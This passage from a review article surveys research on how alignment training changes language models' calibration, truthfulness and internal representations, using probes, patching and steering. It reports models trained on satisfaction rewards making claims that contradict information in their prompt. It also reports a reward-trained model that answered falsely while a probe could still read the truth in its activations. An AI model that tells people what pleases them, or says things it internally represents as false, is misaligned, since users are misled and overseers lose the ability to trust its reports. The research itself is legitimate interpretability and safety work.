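*Machine Bullshit* calls the model before RLHF a "base LLM", but neither of the two papers identifies the exact version. They name only Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both come in base and instruction-tuned versions. The starting models had probably already been through some instruction training. Their printed replies from before RLHF open with "I'd be happy to help you with that", answer the question and offer further help, which a base model with no examples in its prompt would be unlikely to do so consistently.

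If so, the experiment shows how an extra round of training on one narrow reward affects a model that was already an assistant. The causal evidence for this effect is strong because the scenarios stayed the same and only the training changed. A reward for immediate satisfaction, given by a judge who can't check the facts, can make a model contradict information in its prompt, as one would expect from Lang and colleagues' theory.

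It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary alignment, since developers usually combine several rewards, some of which favour accuracy. Claims without evidence became 55.6 percentage points more common in the shopping scenarios but only about 9.4 points more common across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. The choice of reward clearly matters, because the same team reduced false claims by showing the simulated customer what happened after the purchase.

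### Predicting what people choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared true base models with their aligned versions on a much larger scale in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants see a string of letters such as "seaplane" and press one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. A model reads the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. Its score is the pre-training loss, computed only on the participants' responses.

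Aligned models predicted people worse than their base models in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew with each generation:

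| Generation | Average loss of human-likeness (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The Qwen base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening gap doesn't come from worse pre-training. But these effects are all small, and the trend comes from one model family.

Binz and colleagues gave both kinds of model plain transcripts, a format that suits base models. Using the aligned models' own chat formats made their predictions even worse. Aligned models may also predict less well because they spread their probability less widely and so miss the variety in human behaviour, but this can't be the whole explanation. Narrower probabilities alone should leave a model's single most likely prediction right as often as before, and it was right less often.

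These results confirm that alignment moves models away from what pre-training rewards. They don't show that aligned models are worse at stating facts, because predicting people includes predicting their mistakes. If 70% of participants named Venus as the hottest planet and 30% named Mercury, a model that gave "Venus" a probability of 0.7 would predict their answers better than one that gave it 0.99, even though the second model put more probability on the correct answer. For reasoning tasks, where one of the largest losses occurred, Binz and colleagues similarly suggest that base models may capture human biases that training for correct answers then overwrites.

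An aligned model might also retain its knowledge of how people behave without using it here. The scores can't show whether it does, since they reflect only the probabilities a model gives in one setting. But further training can restore human-likeness. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the same collection, got better at predicting people's behavior even in experiments that were new to it, with an average d of 0.28. The target of training again matters more than the fact that it comes after pre-training.

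### Confidence before and after alignment

Calibration is closer to factual knowledge. A model is calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Pre-training encourages calibration because if a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pre-training should already have made such easy improvements to base models.

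GPT-4 is the best-known early case in which alignment changed a model's calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Venus" and "It's Venus". Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but aligned models were not reliably so. Base models also lost their calibration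 when they reasoned step by step before answering, so alignment is not the only cause of poor calibration.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, made one of the newest comparisons. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their aligned versions. They defined a confident answer as one whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, using the geometric mean. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, took the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. In the table, each cell gives the base model first and the aligned model second. The column for the share of confident answers that were wrong follows from their counts:

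| Model | Accuracy | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3%, 41.6% | 97, 1,366 | 4%, 25% | 0.097, 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9%, 37.9% | 50, 1,768 | 3%, 26% | 0.042, 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3%, 45.6% | 38, 596 | 3%, 11% | 0.018, 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7%, 47.6% | 56, 560 | 3%, 11% | 0.017, 0.264 |
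| Qwen3 14B | 51.0%, 43.4% | 104, 2,061 | 4%, 23% | 0.066, 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after alignment. This is partly because aligned models answer confidently more often, including when they are correct. The share of confident answers that were wrong still rose about three- to tenfold, a serious loss of reliability.

The confidence measure also depends on style. If a model gives "Mercury" a probability of 0.7 as a one-word answer, its confidence is 0.7. If it writes "The hottest planet is Mercury", with a probability of 1 for each of the first four words and still 0.7 for "Mercury", the geometric mean rises to 0.93. A model that learns to answer in full sentences can therefore look more confident without changing its estimate of which planet is hottest.

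In a further test of Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and the older Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues gave the aligned models the base models' prompts, which should reduce such effects. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models:

| Model | Base model | Aligned, chat format | Aligned, base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
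| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Giving the aligned model the base model's prompt removed about half of the increase in overconfidence for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Changes to the weights clearly contribute, but so does the chat format, and for Qwen and Llama these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The counts for Qwen3 8B also differ considerably between the two tables, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

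Repeated sampling also became less useful for finding errors after alignment. Huang and colleagues used how much sampled answers varied in meaning to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUC was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for aligned ones. When an aligned model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its base model's answers may have varied.

A model can become overconfident without being trained to flatter people. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy improved, but calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The starting model had apparently already been post-trained, which may explain its high initial error.

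Some information about uncertainty seems to survive alignment. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier research in which the confidence aligned models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers further trained an aligned Qwen3 4B model with three methods on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, while GRPO and DPO did not. This result fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the pre-training loss, but it doesn't show whether the training recovered the base model's information about uncertainty or taught the model new information.

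### How much of alignment is restyling

Other researchers argue that alignment mostly changes how a model presents what it learned in pre-training. This view is called the superficial alignment hypothesis and is related to Lambert's elicitation interpretation.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) kept all the transformer layers of the base Llama 2 model fixed and retrained only the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token. They trained this matrix to imitate the output probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, so any improvement had to come from using the base model's final vector differently.

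| Measure | Base model | New output layer only | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative on TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative on TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Harmful replies to harmful requests, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |

Across the two model sizes, the new output layer recovered 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, 58% of it in mathematics and all of it in safety.

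On one mathematics problem, the new output layer improved how the base model set out its answer but didn't prevent an addition error. The problem was to find the total cost of several dozen pastries at different prices per dozen. The base model just added the three prices. With the new output layer, it multiplied each price by the number of dozens and got 204, 160 and 330 dollars, but then gave the sum as 894. The aligned model used the same steps and got the correct total, 694.

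On TruthfulQA, the base model seems to have had the larger gap between what it knew and what it said. Its final vector contained enough information for far better answers than it gave, and alignment brought much of that information out. But the retrained output layer, much like a probe, could have learned what kind of answer the benchmark favours. Chen and colleagues trained it on the aligned model's responses to 717 TruthfulQA questions, and for the 7B model its matrix contains about 131 million numbers.

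A transfer experiment makes it less likely that the new output layer just memorised facts. Chen and colleagues learned a correction to the 7B model's scores and applied it to the 13B model, whose result on TruthfulQA rose from 23% to 55%, as much as it did with its own new output layer. The correction probably changed mainly how the 13B model answered, while most of the content came from the model itself.

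Lake and colleagues looked for content that alignment removes. Like earlier studies, theirs found that aligned models give less varied answers. On contested questions, two replies from the Llama 2 base model had an average word overlap of 0.17, compared with 0.36 for two replies from Llama 2 Chat. But the base model usually answered yes or no, while the aligned model more often presented both sides in one longer reply. GPT-4 tended to rate a base model's reply as unhelpful when it contained something missing from the aligned model's. On these questions, alignment seems to have combined and filtered what the base model would say without losing much of value.

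Lake and colleagues also tried to make base models reproduce aligned answers through prompting alone. On one set of open-ended questions, the closest of five base replies overlapped with an aligned reply by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.34 between two aligned replies. On the contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The comparison favours the base model because its best match is compared with an average. To get these results, the researchers also had to include a summary of the aligned model's answer in the prompt. The results show that a base model can write such an answer when told what to include, but they are weaker evidence that it would have chosen the same content.

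These studies used Llama 2 and Mistral models of at most 13 billion parameters, and Lake and colleagues deliberately chose questions with several acceptable answers. Combining the base model's replies is useful when a question has two sides, but it would be less useful when there is one correct answer. If the question were which planet is hottest, a reply that gave equal space to Venus and Mercury would be worse than one that named Venus.

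The restyling view is also compatible with alignment creating a gap between what a model knows and what it says. A change to the output layer alone could make a model agree that Mercury is the hottest planet while leaving the computation in every earlier layer unchanged. The results do contradict the idea that alignment generally moves answers away from the truth. Llama 2 became much more truthful on questions about common misconceptions, where a base model tends to repeat popular errors. But Huang and colleagues' aligned models became 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate on trivia, where the difficulty is recalling a name. The answers alone cannot show whether the names these models failed to give are still in the network.

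## Comparing neurons and activations before and after alignment

When an aligned model fails to give a name in answer to a trivia question, researchers can examine its internals to find out whether it still contains that name. The aligned model has the same layers and the same number of neurons as its base model, so researchers can compare a neuron or a direction with its counterpart in the base model, and can copy activations from one model into the other.

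### Patching a fact from one run into another

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons of this kind. Its main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with each base model compared to its fully aligned Instruct version and to a version that had only supervised fine-tuning.

To find where factual information appears in a network, they used activation patching, which means copying part of the activations from one run into another and observing how the output changes. One of their pairs consists of "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and "The city of Seattle is in France", which is false. The prompt first gives four solved examples. After the statement come the words "This statement is:", and the model continues with TRUE or FALSE. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

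1. Run the model on the true statement and save the residual stream at every layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the false statement, for which it should favour FALSE.
3. Run the false statement again, but at one layer and one position, replace the vector with the one saved from the true statement. The later layers continue from this altered state.
4. Record the logit margin between TRUE and FALSE.
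5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer and position.

Suppose the model gives the Seattle statement a probability of 0.1 for TRUE and 0.8 for FALSE. The margin is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. If patching the vector at "France" in one of the middle layers changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2, the margin rises to about 1.3 and the answer changes to TRUE. The word "France" is the same in both statements, but its vector differs because attention has brought information about the city to that position. The vector at "The" is the same in both statements because the text up to that point is identical, so patching it would change nothing.

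Patching had a large effect at the city, the country and the last token in both the base and the aligned models. To compare models, Du and colleagues averaged the margins over all pairs (238 for the city statements) and set the lower half of the range to zero. This left a map of the positions and layers that mattered most. The maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, although individual points differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation was 0.998 for the set that used facts from fine-tuning data.

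Du and colleagues call these points "knowledge storage locations", which is a little stronger than the method supports. Patching shows where information appears as the model processes a sentence, not where the weights store it. In the earliest layers, the vector at the city's position contains little more than the name itself, so patching there has much the same effect as changing the city in the statement. The similar maps do show that both models process these statements through much the same positions and layers. But an average over hundreds of pairs reveals little about any one fact, and Llama's map would look almost the same if alignment had removed its knowledge of one city in twenty.

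The one exception was the fine-tuned Mistral model on negated statements about Spanish words, where its map had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's. This model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% even when the statement was false, so it still answered TRUE after almost any patch. A bias towards one answer can therefore make patching results misleading, just as it can with accuracy.

Du and colleagues then patched between models. They saved vectors from the base model's run on a true statement and inserted them into the aligned model's run on the false one. This almost always moved the aligned model towards TRUE. Patching from the aligned model into the base model often failed. They present these results as heat maps and don't give a success rate.

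The aligned model's later layers can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts. This is evidence that alignment doesn't cut the path from knowledge to output, at least for plain factual statements, though *The Neutral Mask* proposed that it does for political questions. The failures in the other direction suggest that alignment also created new representations that the base model's later layers can't use.

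### Truth, refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues also computed a truth direction for each model and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The truth directions of the base and aligned models were very similar.

A more practical test is whether a probe built from the base model works on the aligned one. Du and colleagues built probes from five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. They also added the truth direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far this moved the answer. An effect of 1 is the largest possible shift. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

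| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model | Effect of Instruct direction on Instruct model | Effect of base direction on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
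| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On the aligned model, the base model's probe was about as accurate as the aligned model's own probe, and its direction changed the answers about as much. For statements about cities, the base probe was 95.9% accurate on the aligned model but 81.1% accurate on the base model. Alignment may have made true and false city statements easier to tell apart, but a badly placed threshold on the base model could also explain the difference. Results for Mistral were similar.

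This is good evidence that alignment preserved the truth direction and that the direction can still affect the aligned model's answers. But the statements are simple, and the prompts contain no pressure to answer wrongly. von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain true and false statements can fail badly when the model is instructed to say something false. A direction can therefore survive alignment and still be unreliable when a user insists on a false claim, such as that Mercury is the hottest planet.

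Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had little similarity to those of the aligned models. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. In the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the base model's direction still caused refusals 85% of the time. The two aligned versions come from separate training runs, so the difference between them doesn't show which training stage changed the direction.

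The difference between truth and refusal makes sense given what alignment rewards. Pre-training already favors representing whether a statement is true, but most web text contains few refusals. The base Llama refused 21% of harmful requests, while the aligned versions refused nearly all of them.

Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of the confidence changes that often follow alignment. They examined entropy neurons, which affect how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens while barely changing which token ranks first. They took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights in each model's last feed-forward layer, then chose the ten of these with the least direct effect on tokens' relative scores. The base and aligned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights.

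They conclude that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. The test doesn't quite establish this, because they identified and compared the neurons by their weights. The same neuron could be more active in the aligned model and so have a larger effect on its confidence. So the cause of the overconfidence that Huang and colleagues measured remains unknown.

### How preference training suppressed toxic language

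The popular idea that alignment bypasses abilities without removing them comes from an earlier experiment. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, an already old model with 355 million parameters. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then searched the feed-forward layers for neurons whose output vectors point in a similar direction to the probe's vector. When active, many of these neurons raise the probability of insults and swear words.

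Lee and colleagues then used DPO to train the model to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme language, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The vectors that promote toxic words remained, but the neurons that add those vectors to the model's internal state had become less active.

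Very small changes to many neurons can keep a later neuron mostly inactive because they add up in the residual stream. For example, a neuron might activate when the stream has a positive component along a certain direction. If that component is 0.5 and 1,000 neurons in earlier layers each change their contribution by −0.001, the component falls to −0.5 and the neuron stays mostly inactive, even though no individual change would look important. Lee and colleagues found such a shift spread over many earlier neurons, and suggested that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model encourages these small, widespread changes.

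*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* concluded that DPO left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. The paper also showed that this change was reversible. The toxicity score fell by half even though the cosine similarity between the weights before and after DPO stayed above 0.99, so a similarity that high is weak evidence that a model still behaves as it did.

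Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, reexamined this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. In the pre-DPO version of each model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average post-DPO activations. If DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this patch should reproduce most of the reduction.

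| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop reproduced by 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity after patching four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The patch reproduced at most a quarter of the drop in toxicity, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues found that DPO changed activations slightly throughout the feed-forward layers. Just over half of all neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction afterward and the rest contributed more, but the reductions were larger in total.

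Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether each neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and somewhat less in Llama and Gemma. The result is weakened by the fact that they had selected these neurons for having changed in the right direction, but it still shows that the effect is widely distributed.

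Yang and colleagues thus disagree sharply with the earlier account about which neurons matter, but they agree that DPO barely changes the weights and that the vectors promoting toxic words remain. "Bypassed" is still fair if it means that the model retains the ability to produce toxic text without using it, but DPO doesn't achieve this mainly by silencing a few toxic neurons.

The experiments show that preference training can suppress toxic language while leaving much of the mechanism that produces it intact, but they don't show that the same happens to factual knowledge, such as which planet is hottest. DPO penalised toxic continuations thousands of times, whereas there is no reason for ordinary alignment to penalise most true statements.

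### Six preference methods and their different effects

Both toxicity studies used DPO, so they can't show whether other alignment methods leave a network similarly intact. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on three small models. Its "base" models are the public instruction-tuned versions, so the results show what further preference training does to a model that is already an assistant.

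The methods include PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, as well as DPO and GRPO. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, and KTO learns from individual answers marked as good or bad.

Sinha and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations which of two answers people or graders had preferred. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer:

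| Training method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

KTO and GRPO made the preferred answer easier to detect in all three models. DPO and ORPO made it harder to detect in Llama and Qwen but had little effect in SmolLM. PPO and SimPO barely changed the accuracy.

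These differences may have causes other than the methods' objectives. The methods used different versions of the same preference data, and ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's. ORPO also reduced Llama's average score on a test of conversation from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker probe result may be part of a general decline. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the models' internal structure because their training runs changed the models little. The paper attributes KTO's result to heavier penalties for bad answers, but the settings it lists give good and bad answers equal weight.

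Sinha and colleagues also trained a network to find features that a model shares with its earlier version. They report that DPO mostly rotated the shared features, while ORPO weakened them. However, about 95% of the features the network learned were never active, and several of the Llama comparisons did not meet the paper's own standard for reconstructing the activations. The probe results are therefore more reliable than this explanation of what caused them.

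The study suggests that the term "alignment" is too broad to predict what happens inside a model, because two training runs with the same aim and starting model can have opposite effects on a probe's results. The study offers little evidence about facts, since people can prefer an answer for its tone or length. Sinha and colleagues also made no interventions, so their results don't show whether the information their probes found affects what the models write.

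### Questions a model knows it can't answer

Part of a model's factual knowledge is knowing what it doesn't know. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that stop saying "I don't know" after further training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions that all have answers. Afterwards, the model more often invented answers to unanswerable questions.

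Shi and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations from before this fine-tuning to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The same probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining, so the information was present in much the same form even though the model expressed it less often. Separately, 60 training updates on examples of "I don't know" restored much of the lost behaviour. This is consistent with the probe result, but a model might also learn a new behaviour that quickly.

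The researchers then reset selected neurons to their weights from before fine-tuning and adjusted them to work with the rest of the network. To measure the effect, they subtracted how often the model declined answerable questions from how often it declined unanswerable ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero. Averaged over five tests, the score rose from 31 percentage points to 43. Resetting randomly chosen neurons, with the same kind of adjustment, raised it to 36, so 5 of the 12 points gained didn't depend on which neurons were reset.

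Shi and colleagues' training clearly reduced what the model expresses more than what a probe can read. But their "base" model was already aligned, and the training specialised it in answering questions. Earlier alignment had probably taught it to admit ignorance. The harm came from training examples that always contained an answer, so supervised fine-tuning can create this gap without any human preference for confident replies.

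As in Laubrock's study, the probes may rely on visible clues, because unanswerable questions often mention things that don't exist or make a false assumption.

### Directions that rotate

If a probe trained on the model before alignment still works afterward, the aligned model represents the information in nearly the same way as before. A researcher learns less by training a new probe on the aligned model, because the new probe can succeed even if the representation has changed completely.

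*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports very different results from these two tests in a comparison of Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO on school mathematics. Nabi gave both models 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, and computed the direction separating the two kinds of prompt at each layer. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after GRPO averaged 0.453 and fell to 0.17 in one of the middle layers. Yet new probes separated the prompts perfectly in both models, with an AUC of 1.00.

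The old direction may still be useful after a rotation of this size. Suppose a base model places one kind of prompt at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and training moves them to (0.45, 0.89) and (−0.45, −0.89). The old direction is the horizontal axis, and its cosine similarity with the new one is 0.45. It still scores the first kind of prompt at 0.45 and the second at −0.45, so it separates them as long as individual prompts don't vary much around these points. Nabi reports how well new probes worked on the trained model but not how well the old ones did. Even within the starting model, two equally successful ways of finding the direction gave vectors with an average similarity of 0.85, so some of the difference between the old and new directions arises because the data don't determine a single direction.

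The experiment also provides no direct evidence about truth. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, and a classifier based on word frequencies separated them with an AUC of 0.991. Nabi didn't carry out the GRPO training, so other differences between the two public models may have contributed to the rotation.

Reinforcement learning does not always rotate a model's representations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an early run that compared four base models with versions of them trained only by reinforcement learning. A direction related to safety kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, and the AUC of the base model's probe changed by at most 0.002. But the activations had barely changed, so the paper rightly draws no general conclusion about reinforcement learning. The difference from Nabi's result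 may only reflect how much each training run changed its model.

A direction can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes a great deal. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured how often a model answers from a passage in its prompt. DPO raised this from 57.7% to 93.2% within the first fifth of training. Throughout training, the direction associated with using the passage kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the base model's. Pushing the base model's activations along its own direction, without any training, produced up to 40% of DPO's gain, while random directions had no such effect. DPO seems to have made the model rely more on something it had already learned in pre-training.

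The same could happen when a model learns to agree with users. If a base model already represents what a user believes, preference training could increase the effect of that belief on the answer without changing the truth direction. A researcher who compared only truth directions would find no change, even if the model now agreed with a user who said Mercury is the hottest planet.

Other training does appear to move the truth direction. After fine-tuning made Qwen 2.5 14B broadly malicious, Sturgeon and colleagues found that its truth direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the original. Fine-tuning a model to play a historical figure caused no comparable rotation. The malicious model's rotation could have distorted its truth scores, so they scored it again with the original model's probe. They conclude that its activations really had moved along the original truth direction.

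In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues warned in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject may not be realistic substitutes for models with ordinary chat training. They found that narrow training adds a strong bias to a model's activations, which researchers can detect even when the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed this bias.

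The warning applies to much of the evidence on internal changes. Lee and colleagues trained only against toxicity, Nabi's GRPO model was trained on school mathematics, and Shi and colleagues used one set of questions at a time. Du and colleagues compared base models with general-purpose assistants, so their results are the best evidence of how ordinary alignment affects factual knowledge.

### What "knowledge survives alignment" means

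These studies all find that something survives further training, but they don't all mean the same thing by it:

| Study | Models compared | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Base and aligned | The locations where facts affect the answer, and the truth direction |
| Lee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | Base, before and after DPO | The vectors that promote toxic words |
| Sinha and colleagues | Aligned, before and after more preference training | Information about which answer people prefer, though not always as easy to read |
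| Shi and colleagues | Aligned, before and after training on questions | A direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions |
| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B, before and after GRPO | A distinction that a new probe can still read |

If information appears at the same location, the model probably processes the question in the same way, but it may no longer reach the same answer. A shared direction is stronger evidence that the information survived, because a probe fitted before alignment can't have learned anything from the aligned model. If only a probe fitted after alignment succeeds, the information could have survived, or the model could have relearned it in another form during alignment. None of these results alone shows that the aligned model uses the information. Du and colleagues' patching and steering come closest to showing this, because they changed the aligned model's answers.

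Their experiments used statements that the models could mostly classify correctly, so they show how knowledge survives when a model still expresses it. A researcher could run a harder test with Huang and colleagues' trivia questions by selecting those that a base model answers correctly and its aligned version doesn't, then patching the base model's activations into the aligned model as it answers. If the aligned model then gave the right name, its later layers could still express the fact, and the failure would lie in an earlier step. If it didn't, even though the base model's probe could find the name in the aligned model's own activations, alignment would probably have changed how the later layers turn that information into an answer.

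## Testing whether internal knowledge affects the answer

A probe can find the right answer in a model's activations even if no later layer uses it. Suppose a model's final vector is (−1, 2). The model answers YES if the first component is positive and NO if it is negative. The second component is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one. A probe that reads the second component is always right, but the model would still answer NO if that component were 20 or −20.

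Ablation and similar interventions test whether the model uses the information. A researcher can remove a neuron or a direction, multiply a neuron's activation by some factor, or steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. The idea of steering models towards the truth goes back at least to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). According to *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), Li, Patel and colleagues moved activations along directions associated with truthfulness while the model was writing, and its answers became more honest.

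### Why an intervention needs a random control

Almost any change to a model's activations will alter some of its answers, and some of the altered answers will be right by chance. Basu and colleagues controlled for this in a study that asked models to spot urgent cases among 400 patient messages. One model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which researchers can switch off. On the 200 messages written by physicians, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. Switching off the concepts most associated with each type of hazard corrected 17 of the 85 misses, but made the model miss 25 hazards it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made it miss 29 hazards it had caught. Without the random control, the 17 corrections might have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

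In another model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a linear probe separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.98, while the model's replies caught only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but an AUC and a detection rate are different measures, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The source of a message was also a clue to whether it was a hazard. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless messages, and the rest came from real patients. A classifier that used only the source would therefore have an AUC of about 0.83.

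At the highest strength, steering Qwen along the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 catches. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses, fewer than the 7 corrected by steering along a random direction.

A fair control makes a change of the same kind and size at an arbitrary place in the model. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) suppresses neurons associated with invented references, then suppresses the same number of random neurons in five trials. It also checks that the model still follows the required output format, since a damaged model might make fewer errors only because it produces fewer usable references.

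Even an intervention that has a larger effect than its control may not have the intended effect. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* removed 200 selected features to try to improve a model's judgement about when to refuse a question. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of removing random features. But for questions about entities the model knew, incorrect answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to zero.

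Finding no effect can also be misleading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that, after training with rewards, never answered truthfully in trials involving a rival. A probe could still read the truth from its activations perfectly. Steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each of four strengths. But because the model gave no truthful answers to begin with, the test could only have detected an increase. It would have missed any role the direction had in keeping the answers false.

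### A few neurons that predict false answers

*H-Neurons* is the best-known attempt to trace false answers to particular neurons and determine when those neurons acquired that role. To collect answers that were reliably right or wrong, the researchers asked each model every trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o then marked the words in each reply that contained the answer, such as the name of a planet.

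They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output at each token:

$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\, w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

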